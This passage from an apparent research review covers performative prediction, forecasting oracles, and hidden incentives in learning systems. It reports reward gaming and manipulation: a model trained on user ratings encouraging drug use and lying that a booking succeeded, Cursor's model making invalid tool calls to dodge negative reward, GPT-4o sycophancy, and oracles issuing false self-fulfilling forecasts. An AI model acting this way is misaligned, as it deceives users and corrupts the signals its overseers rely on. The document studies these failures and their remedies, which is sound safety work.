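Instead of changing the score, a designer can change what the forecaster optimises. Let f(p) be the event's chance once people have seen the forecast p, and let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the chance is q. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution, which in this setting are

performatively optimal: p* maximises S(p, f(p)) over all p
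performatively stable: p* maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p.

A stable forecast must be the best forecast for the world it produced, but it need not do better than other forecasts would in the worlds they would have produced. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. When f(p*) is held constant, the best forecast is f(p*), so p* is best only if it equals f(p*).

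They also describe the stable forecast as the equilibrium of a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses a forecast to match the oracle's belief about the event, and the other chooses a belief to match what would happen after the forecast. If both choose at once, every equilibrium is a fixed point. If the forecasting part moves first and accounts for the other's response, it picks the performatively optimal forecast, and so misreports. The two cases correspond to causal and evidential decision theory, which also disagree in Newcomb's problem. If an oracle follows causal decision theory and regards the link from its forecast to the outcome as non-causal, its only ratifiable choices are fixed points. An oracle that reasons evidentially chooses the performative optimum.

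The simplest way to find a stable forecast is retraining. The forecaster publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and adopts that frequency as its next forecast. In the fuel example, a forecaster that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and 0.325, and each round shrinks the distance to the stable forecast of 1/3 by 60%. Gradient steps with a stop-gradient on the outcome move the forecast in the same direction more gradually.

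Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such steps converge to a fixed point if they are small enough, the forecaster starts close enough, and the event's sensitivity to the forecast is below γ/β at that point. Here γ and β are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the scoring rule, which determines how fast the penalty for an error grows. For squared error the two are equal, so raising the forecast by one percentage point must change the event's chance by less than one percentage point. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar condition for retraining whole models. When the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches) and the sensitivity is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any start. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions does not hold.

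A stable forecast can be higher or lower than the best-scoring one. In another of their examples, a coin that already favours heads becomes more biased when the forecast says so. If a forecast of p makes the chance of heads 0.45 + 0.3p, the stable forecast is 64%. The best-scoring forecast is 75%, which raises the true chance to only 67.5%. The forecaster exaggerates the bias because a more biased coin is easier to predict, whereas in the fuel example it gained by playing down the risk. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal solutions are close together when the influence is weak and the loss is strongly convex. A stop-gradient therefore makes the most difference for forecasts that many people act on.

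### Differentiating before or after averaging

In practice, a forecaster learns from outcomes, without access to f. Suppose it forecasts a shortage at p = 0.3, which makes the true chance 0.32. The program records the outcome Y, which is 1 or 0, and differentiates the loss (Y − p)² with respect to p to get a slope of 2(p − Y). On average this slope is 2(0.3 − 0.32) = −0.04, so gradient descent raises the forecast toward 1/3. The program needs no explicit stop-gradient, because a recorded outcome is already a constant.

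Policy gradients without decoupled approval take into account the forecast's influence on events, so they move the same forecast the other way. The system tries forecasts around 0.3. Since the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p², lower forecasts score better on average, and the system moves toward 0. A system that learned the average score of every forecast and picked the best would also choose 0.

The difference comes down to the order of two operations:

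average of the slopes: E[∇S(p, Y)], which leads to fixed points
slope of the average: ∇E[S(p, Y)], which leads to performative optima.

The order matters because the probabilities in the average depend on p. Treutlein and Hudson note that an outer loop that selects learning algorithms by their total score would favour those without a stop-gradient.

They also show that a prediction market can have the same effect as a stop-gradient. In their model, the market's forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by capital. If every trader has only a small share of the capital, none can gain much by moving the market, so each does best by being accurate, and the market's forecast is close to a fixed point. If one trader has a large share, that trader can profit by distorting the market's forecast, and the small traders' individual forecasts are then more accurate than the market's.

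### Why ordinary training already leaves influence out

A forecast might also make later questions easier to answer, for instance by persuading people to stick to a routine. Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, argues that supervised learning, in which a model learns from questions paired with correct answers, gives the model little reason to make such forecasts.

Suppose that distorting the answer to the first question adds 0.1 to the loss on that question but makes the second question so easy that the loss on it falls by 0.5. A learner that minimised the total loss would distort the answer, but the program computes each question's gradient separately. The first gradient penalises whatever part of the network produced the distortion. The second reinforces whatever part answered the easy question well, which need not be the same part. Parts that exploit the easy question without helping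 to create it get the same reinforcement without the penalty, so they can displace the part that manipulates. Reinforcement learning is different because it is designed to pass credit back from later results to earlier actions.

Demski calls the result partial agency, meaning that the system optimises through some channels and ignores others. He had tended to assume that capable agents would exploit every channel and that attempts to prevent this would fail. But a good forecaster should fit its beliefs to the world without changing the world to match them, so designers want partial agency here. He tentatively concludes that most learning processes also reward partial agency by default, because they learn from separate episodes.

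Demski calls the intuitions behind this informal argument very rough, and he points out a gap in it. If the same part of the network happens to both manipulate the first answer and exploit the second question, that part receives the 0.5 as well as the 0.1, and training strengthens it. He thinks this situation is fragile because other parts can also learn to exploit the easy question.

### When no forecast is accurate

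A learner can settle on a fixed point only if one exists. Suppose each bridge in a region has a 50% chance of failing unless engineers repair it, and they repair every bridge whose forecast risk is above 5%. A forecast of 5% or less leaves the true risk at 50%, and any higher forecast reduces it to zero, so no forecast is accurate. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 50% forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the outcome flips when the forecast crosses one half.

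Such thresholds are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's likelihood of graduating jumps when the predicted chance of graduating falls below the cutoff for extra help. Even where a single stable model exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard, which means computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do it in general.

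Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by having the forecaster choose at random among the models it produced during training. They prove that this mixture is stable, however people respond, if the learning method has vanishing regret. Regret is how much worse the learner did than the best single model would have done on the same data. Ordinary gradient descent has vanishing regret for convex losses.

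Forecasts can be stable in this sense without being accurate, as the bridge example shows. A stop-gradient learner that takes small steps ends up forecasting around 5%. The true risk is 50% just below the threshold, so the average step up from there is nine times as large as the average step down from just above it. The steps balance when one in ten forecasts falls below the threshold. Engineers leave those bridges alone and half of them fail, but none of the others do, so 5% of all bridges fail. Every individual forecast is badly wrong, but the forecaster's record looks perfect because its forecasts of about 5% come true 5% of the time.

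Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter definition of regret that would expose the problem. They compare the forecaster with an expert who knows what the true chance became after each forecast. By that standard, regret vanishes if and only if the average error vanishes, and the average error cannot vanish for the bridges.

A score-maximising system would do better here. It would forecast slightly more than 5% for every bridge, the engineers would repair them all, and its expected loss would be about 0.003. Its forecasts would still be false, but no bridge would fail. The incentive to make events predictable is harmless when the predictable outcome is also good, but the scoring rule rewards predictability whether or not the outcome is good.

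### Learning only from answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that removes the influence from the training data. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automated system then waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer, and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward for answer o to a question about some quantity F is

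R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle maximises this by reporting E[F | E], the value to expect if nobody reads the answer.

Their analysis assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade its operators to release it. An ordinary reward-maximiser would give that answer if being released let it collect more reward. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by doing so, because it can earn reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the method works for a system that has no reward function and only predicts the next item in a sequence.

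The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors respond to its forecasts. When a forecast is published, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6 and the company earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

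Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because someone who asks a question and reads the answer is never in the world that the answer describes. This is a serious problem for an investor, but it helps the engineers in the bridge example. A counterfactual oracle would tell them that each bridge has a 50% chance of failing if nobody acts, and they would repair the bridges. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about risks in general, which people want to forecast so that they can prevent them.

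Users must also leave some answers unread, because the oracle learns only from those. If they hide one answer in a hundred, they need a hundred questions for each training example. They must also be able to measure the predicted event after an answer is erased. For example, an oracle that predicts whether a medical treatment will work can learn only if doctors test the treatment without having seen the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures occur only inside the oracle's planning model. People then don't have to hide answers, but the design depends on how well the model represents a world in which no one reads them.

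A second oracle can undo the protection. If users respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the first oracle's reward depends on a world where people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating the question. This is hard to enforce when many organisations run their own oracles, since hiding one oracle's answer does not hide the others'. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also concludes that the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on the exact counterfactual, on how the model represents it, and on interactions with other oracles. It describes the ideal oracle as one that ignores all consequences of its forecasts, but says that nobody knows how to train one reliably.

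### Choosing among several accurate forecasts

Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to prefer an oracle with a stop-gradient over one that maximises its score. The stop-gradient oracle's forecasts match its beliefs, so people can rely on them. If there are several fixed points, it also does not choose among them to improve its score. Treutlein and Hudson still think it safest to ask only about events that the oracle cannot influence, because searching for a fixed point may lead to bad outcomes.

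A bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues puts both reasons to the test. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast p of a run on a bank, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. With squared error, the best-scoring forecast is 100%. It makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%. A score-maximising system would therefore announce that a bank run is certain, and very probably cause one.

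A stop-gradient learner never gives this answer, but whether the bank survives depends on where the learner starts. The sensitivity of f is 0.4 at the first fixed point, 1.225 at the second and 0.64 at the third, so the learner moves away from 60% and toward one of the other two. It settles at 10% if its first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if its first forecast is higher, in which case nine banks in ten suffer a run. The system has no incentive to cause these runs, and its forecasts are accurate, but another equally accurate forecast would have prevented most of them.

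This problem does not show up in the forecaster's record. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted" by the data it induces. Events forecast at 90% happen 90% of the time, and nobody observes what would have happened if the forecast had been 10%.

Repeated training can also favour influential forecasts without searching for them. Suppose someone often asks an assistant to predict what they will do next and tends to follow the prediction. Predictions that work well as suggestions come true more often, so the assistant learns to repeat them and the person's behaviour becomes more regular. The assistant and the person end up at a self-fulfilling forecast, even though no single update gives credit for the influence.

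If designers know how people will react, they can start the learner on the safe side of 60%, or use it only where the only fixed point is acceptable. Heitzig proposes a method that doesn't rely on a good start. A rule fixed in advance determines the set of probabilities the oracle reports, so the oracle has nothing to choose. The rule selects the smallest set that contains exactly the chances that could result if readers acted on any part of it. If the oracle reports intervals, then under a mild assumption about how people react to them, the interval runs from the event's chance without a forecast to the fixed point that retraining would reach from there. In the fuel example, if the chance of a shortage without a forecast is 20%, the oracle reports a range from 20% to 33%.

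For the bank, the answer depends on how nervous depositors already are. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 30%, the range is 10% to 30%, and if it is 70%, the range is 70% to 90%. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that includes every fixed point, but its range here would be 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use to a depositor. Both versions require the oracle to estimate how people would react to every answer it might give. A score-maximising oracle would need much the same estimates to find the false forecast that scores best.

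## The objection that hidden incentives can return

A recommender trained with a stop-gradient gets no credit for making its users more predictable. But predictable users click more reliably, so the company that runs the recommender would still see better results if its users became more predictable. If anything else in the training process responds to those results, the incentive can return.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that a common addition to training can bring back a hidden incentive. They favour hiding incentives from learners because a designer can then discourage every way of manipulating users without listing them. But they consider the usual methods brittle when developers don't understand what is hiding the incentive, because a seemingly harmless change to the training setup may uncover it.

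### Learners that change their own data

Distributional shift is a change over time in the data that a learning system encounters. A crash-prediction system trained in summer faces this when winter brings snow to the roads. Krueger and colleagues call the shift auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it.

A recommender can change its data in two ways. It can change who uses the site, for example by showing inflammatory articles that attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. It can also change what a given reader wants, since people who have seen a false story once are more likely to believe it when they see it again. Both changes can make clicks easier to predict, so the recommender's accuracy can rise even if it gets no better at judging what people like.

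Auto-induced shift can be welcome. A collision alarm that works well makes its own predictions false, because drivers brake. The shift can also do harm when the model has no incentive to cause it. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that cut back their treatment because of this rating would endanger them.

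Krueger and colleagues define four terms to separate the shift from the incentive to cause it. An incentive is present when a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour at a rate above chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

Ordinary machine learning already depends on hiding incentives from the learner. A model would score better on a test if it memorised the answers, so developers keep the test data out of training. The incentive to memorise them is still present, but the learner can't respond to it. A stop-gradient or a one-step horizon works the same way. A path-specific objective removes the incentive itself by changing what the agent maximises, so that tampering or manipulation no longer improves it.

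A learner may behave well only because it is too weak or too unlucky to find the strategy an incentive rewards, so good behaviour does not prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### A forecast that makes the next one easier

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each is 0. But whenever the learner's forecast for y₂ exceeds 0.5, the next y₁ is exactly 0 and therefore trivial to predict. The loss is squared error. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the expected losses per step are

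forecasting 0 for both: 1 + 1 = 2
forecasting 0 for y₁ and just over 0.5 for y₂: 0 + 1.25 = 1.25.

The second strategy is worse at predicting y₂ but has a lower total loss. Gradient descent doesn't learn it, even without an explicit stop-gradient, because it adjusts the forecast for y₂ using only the slope of the current error. On average that slope pushes the forecast back toward 0, and the slope doesn't depend on whether y₁ will be easier to predict on the next step.

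### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward depends on both actions:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. If the agent cooperates with probability p at every step, its average reward is (p − 1)/2, so constant cooperation earns 0 and constant defection earns −½. The slope of this average with respect to p is +½, the sum of −½ from the current action and +1 from the previous one.

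The agent learns with the score-function estimator and counts only the reward for the current step. Its update therefore includes the immediate −½ for cooperating but not the later +1, so it should learn to defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its later circumstances, which the one-step horizon is supposed to rule out.

### How selection reveals the incentive

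Population-based training tunes a learner's settings, such as the size of its update steps, by training many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts the settings. The copies include the learned parameters as well as the settings, so the method can directly favour a behaviour that gradient descent would never reinforce. The method is an outer loop, a process that selects or tunes learners by their results, while gradient descent is the inner loop.

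Krueger and colleagues ran both tests with and without population-based training, which ranked the learners by their performance on the last step of each interval. Without it, the learners passed both tests, almost never pursuing the hidden incentive. With population-based training, large populations often failed, although the researchers had not changed the loss, the rewards or the inner learning rule.

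Larger populations and shorter intervals between selections both made failure more likely. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that has developed the profitable behaviour by chance, for example one whose forecast for y₂ has drifted above 0.5. The inner loop pushes that forecast back toward 0, but frequent selection can copy the learner faster than the inner loop corrects the copies.

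Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The first is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the inner loop. If selection happens every ten steps, a learner that cooperated on the ninth step gets a higher reward on the tenth, and selection is based on that reward. To test this explanation, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used the score-function estimator to maximise total reward over the last T steps. The agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1. This shows that outer loops other than population-based training can also reveal the incentive.

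A longer period cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training also produced cooperation when T was 1. The second mechanism is a correlation between a learner's present policy and its present state. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Selection therefore favours it, even though its present action did not produce the benefit. Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing is the right choice in Newcomb's problem because of a similar correlation.

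Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns ½, so selection replaces a second learner with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy also earns ½, because the previous action in its environment was cooperation. The original earns −½, because its own previous action was defection. By the payoffs in the table, both defectors earn −½ one step later, while the three cooperators still earn 0. Selection then starts to replace the defectors with cooperators.

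### Q-learning without an outer loop

The correlation can cause failure even without selection. Krueger and colleagues trained Q-learning agents that counted only the current reward. The agents acted at random on 10% of steps and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimated value. An action's estimated value was the average of all the rewards the agent had received for it.

If both previous actions were equally common, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent mostly repeats its previous action, so most of its defections follow other defections and earn −½, while most of its cooperative actions follow cooperation and earn 0. As in the uncorrected version of decoupled approval, the policy confounds the comparison between the two actions.

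As a result, an agent can get stuck in a cycle. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections earn ½ and raise its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defection and repeatedly earns −½ until cooperation looks better.

Krueger and colleagues show five runs in detail. In three of them, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, and in the other two it learned to defect. Ten of the full set of 30 runs failed, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

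To produce these failures, the researchers had to give each agent an artificial memory of earning −½ for defecting and start it with cooperation as its previous action. Without this kind of preparation, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a one-step learner can fail without an outer loop, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

### Context swapping

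Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. Because population-based training compares learners with each other, cooperating lowers a learner's relative score. If N is larger than the number of steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

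Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners in both tests. It also prevented all the Q-learning failures. But with only ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues report this exception but don't explain it.

The method also assumes that the copies remain similar. Farquhar and colleagues, in their work on path-specific objectives, point out that the copies can become less similar after training starts. A learner that moves to another copy then faces a different problem, rather than the same problem without its own influence. This matters little in the unit tests, where only the previous step affects the environment, but it matters a great deal when the environment consists of people whose tastes keep changing.

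### The recommender simulation

To see whether the unit tests predict behaviour in a more complicated setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article. User types that like the top article then visit more often. Each type also becomes more interested in whatever the recommender shows it.

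The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training, which trained 20 recommenders and selected among them by accuracy every ten steps. They ran each version 20 times from matching starting points.

With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single type of user typically took over the site within a few hundred steps. The simulation had drift built in, and selection increased it. This result held as long as the user types were about equally common at first and loyalty changed faster than interests.

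Some of the extra drift may come from greater accuracy rather than a revealed incentive. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens their interest in it, and population-based training made the recommenders more accurate. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more drift above it. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The comparison is useful but imperfect because it pools all stages of training, and recommenders that reach high accuracy early have more time to change their users.

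Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the users in different copies come to want different things, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with path-specific objectives, using 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender freely influence users' loyalty, since a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score that population-based training used to select recommenders, basing it on imputed interests rather than users' actual ones. They tried imputing interests from a fixed state, from a policy baseline of random recommendations, and from a state baseline.

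All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy fell very little, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift.

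The path-specific objectives did not stop the drift, because users' interests are not stable in this simulation. Users grow fonder of anything they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more, whatever its incentives, because it shows the same topics repeatedly.

Farquhar and colleagues can reply that they aimed to remove the recommender's reason to change its users, not to keep users as they were. If that worked, one would expect less drift. They also decline to say how much drift would be ideal, because they don't know what good behaviour toward users' preferences would look like. This reply fairly defends the method, but users' interests still change, and a company that wants to prevent this needs additional measures.

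The correction in the rerun helped because it applied to the outer loop's score. A stop-gradient in the inner loop would have changed nothing, because gradient descent in this simulation already did not account for the recommender's effect on later users. A developer who adds a new layer of selection therefore has to check whether that layer rewards the effect that the inner loop leaves out.

### Recommenders and chatbots in use

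A deployed recommender can change the people who supply its data. In a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of the social network X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions.

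Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to conservative activist accounts that users followed because of the algorithm and kept following after it was off. Those accounts supply posts for the user's later feed, so this is auto-induced distributional shift in a real product. A company therefore could not measure its algorithm's past influence just by turning it off. However, the experiment doesn't show whether X's training rewarded the influence, and the change in opinion may have been a side effect.

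Side effects could explain a lot of drift in recommenders. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates the loop in which people's choices train a recommender and the recommender then influences their next choices. When people made a fixed share of their choices through the recommender, the variety of what each person consumed fell over time with every algorithm and dataset tested. This result doesn't require an outer loop.

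There is evidence that user feedback gives chatbots an incentive to influence users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations examined. But in a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

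The ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, probably because many of these users expressed regret. User ratings can therefore penalise harm that users notice within the conversation, but may reward harm they don't notice. The data are limited because people choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

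Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would give the model this incentive. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model (a reward model trained on people's preferences) to choose the best. Harmful answers became neither much more nor much less common when the preference model had more answers to choose from. It mostly filtered out the incentive in the raw ratings, but it didn't favor harmless answers either.

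When a model trains directly on user ratings, it can learn to manipulate people even with a very short horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users, in conversations where the model replied once or twice. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

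A one-step horizon does not protect against manipulation in this case because the manipulated rating arrives within that step. Extending the horizon to as many as ten steps did not significantly increase harm, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

They also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a travel-booking task where the booking tool failed, the model trained without this filter learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped the lies, but the model then learned to get good ratings by talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

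A model has also learned to exploit rewards that came from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At first, the company discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded failures never received a negative reward.

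The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward. In both cases the model changed its training data through the actions that training reinforced. Both are examples of a revealed incentive in a deployed system, and neither required an outer loop.

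The closest real case to population-based training is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. People preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that this version flattered users and prolonged conversations too much, but OpenAI released it. The company withdrew it within days, after users complained of absurd flattery.

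The trial with users worked as an outer loop, since it compared whole models by results that individual training updates did not measure. But the flattery probably did not start there. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. This and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The inner loop therefore already rewarded answers that pleased users, and the outer loop favoured a model that had learned to give them. OpenAI also selected only once, from a few candidates, whereas population-based training repeats its selection many times in one run.

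In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A longer-term measure would penalise flattery that users soon tire of. It would also reward lasting changes in users, which ratings of single answers mostly leave out. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful to them.

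People may also return because they have become dependent on the chatbot, and a count of returning users doesn't show which reason applies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their problems may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but in either case a company that selected models by how often people return would favour the ones that such users found hardest to leave.

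## The objection that such agents lose to those who predict them

Even if the effect the designer removed never returns as a hidden incentive, removing it can reduce what the agent earns. Policy gradients ignore the parameter channel, so when other people or programs respond to an agent's policy, training leaves out part of what the policy earns. In Newcomb's problem, this costs the learner almost a million dollars a round.

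Bell and colleagues expect such situations to be common wherever AI systems interact with people or with each other. For example, someone may skip a cat video she would enjoy because she knows that if she watched it, the site would show her little else. Whether the recommendation succeeds therefore depends on both the video and her beliefs about the recommender's policy.

### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

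Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. They share their parameters, so each cooperates with the same probability p, but they draw their actions independently. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A lone defector earns 5, and the cooperator it exploits earns 0. On average,

cooperating earns 3p
defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

Weighting the two by how often the agent does each gives J(p) = 1 + 3p − p², and the slope splits into two parts:

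full derivative: 3 − 2p
action term: 3p − (1 + 4p) = −(1 + p)
parameter term: 4 − p.

The full derivative is positive at every p, so the best policy is to always cooperate, which earns 3. But the score-function estimator follows only the action term, which is negative at every p, so it trains the copies to always defect and earn 1. At p = 0.9, for example, each copy earns 2.89 on average, but defecting earns 4.6 and cooperating only 2.7, so training makes both copies defect more.

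The result changes if the copies draw their actions from the same random seed. They then always act the same way, so cooperating earns 3, defecting earns 1, and the estimator learns to cooperate. Alternatively, the designer can credit each copy's action with both copies' rewards. Cooperating raises the other copy's reward by 4 − p on average, which is exactly the missing term. This works because the parameter channel here runs through a second sampled action, which the training program can record. The designer can't use this method when the other party just reads the source code.

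In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) trace the copies' defection to an assumption they call decoupled agency, that an agent's policy is separate from the world it predicts. Their alternative is an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. If it believes that similar agents behave similarly, it treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate, as evidential decision theory recommends. They prove that such an agent's policy eventually becomes close to the best one according to the agent's own beliefs, provided that its initial hypotheses include the true world, with the agent itself in it. Their main construction meets this condition by considering every computable universe, so it is an ideal to aim at that nobody could run.

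Imperfect similarity can also support cooperation. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), agents observe only one number measuring how similar they are, and simple learning methods can then find cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defines an equilibrium for players with a similarity between 0 and 1. At a similarity of 0, it is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. At 1, the players are exact copies and must play whichever shared strategy is best for them. In one of the games the paper studies, any similarity above one half makes full cooperation the only equilibrium.

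### Policies that a learner can settle on

The standard model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which both can also depend on the policy π:

standard reward: R(s, a, s′)
Newcomblike reward: R(s, a, s′, π).

They study value-based learners such as Q-learning, which estimate the reward from each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Their main theorem assumes that the learner eventually chooses only actions that look best, or nearly so, and that if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that final policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner converges to is ratifiable, because if some other action were better under that policy, accurate estimates would show it and the learner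 would change its policy.

When an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are those that form a Nash equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, the only ratifiable policy is to always defect.

The loss can be far larger than the gain that tempts the learner. In one of their examples, an agent picks the first of two actions with probability x and earns

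first action: 1 − 100(x − ½)²
second action: −100(x − ½)².

The first action is always better by 1, so a learner that keeps exploring can only settle on choosing it every time. That policy earns −24, while the best policy, which chooses the first action 50.5% of the time, earns about 0.5.

In other cases, ignoring the parameter channel is harmless. Suppose two copies earn 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If x is the probability of choosing a, the action term is 3x − 1 and the full derivative is 6x − 2. The action term is half the full derivative, so a learner that ignores the parameter channel moves in the same direction as one that counts it, but more slowly. Both learners end at a if they start above x = 1/3 and get stuck at b if they start below. Ignoring the channel changes a learner's direction only when the parameter term has the opposite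 sign to the action term and is larger in magnitude.

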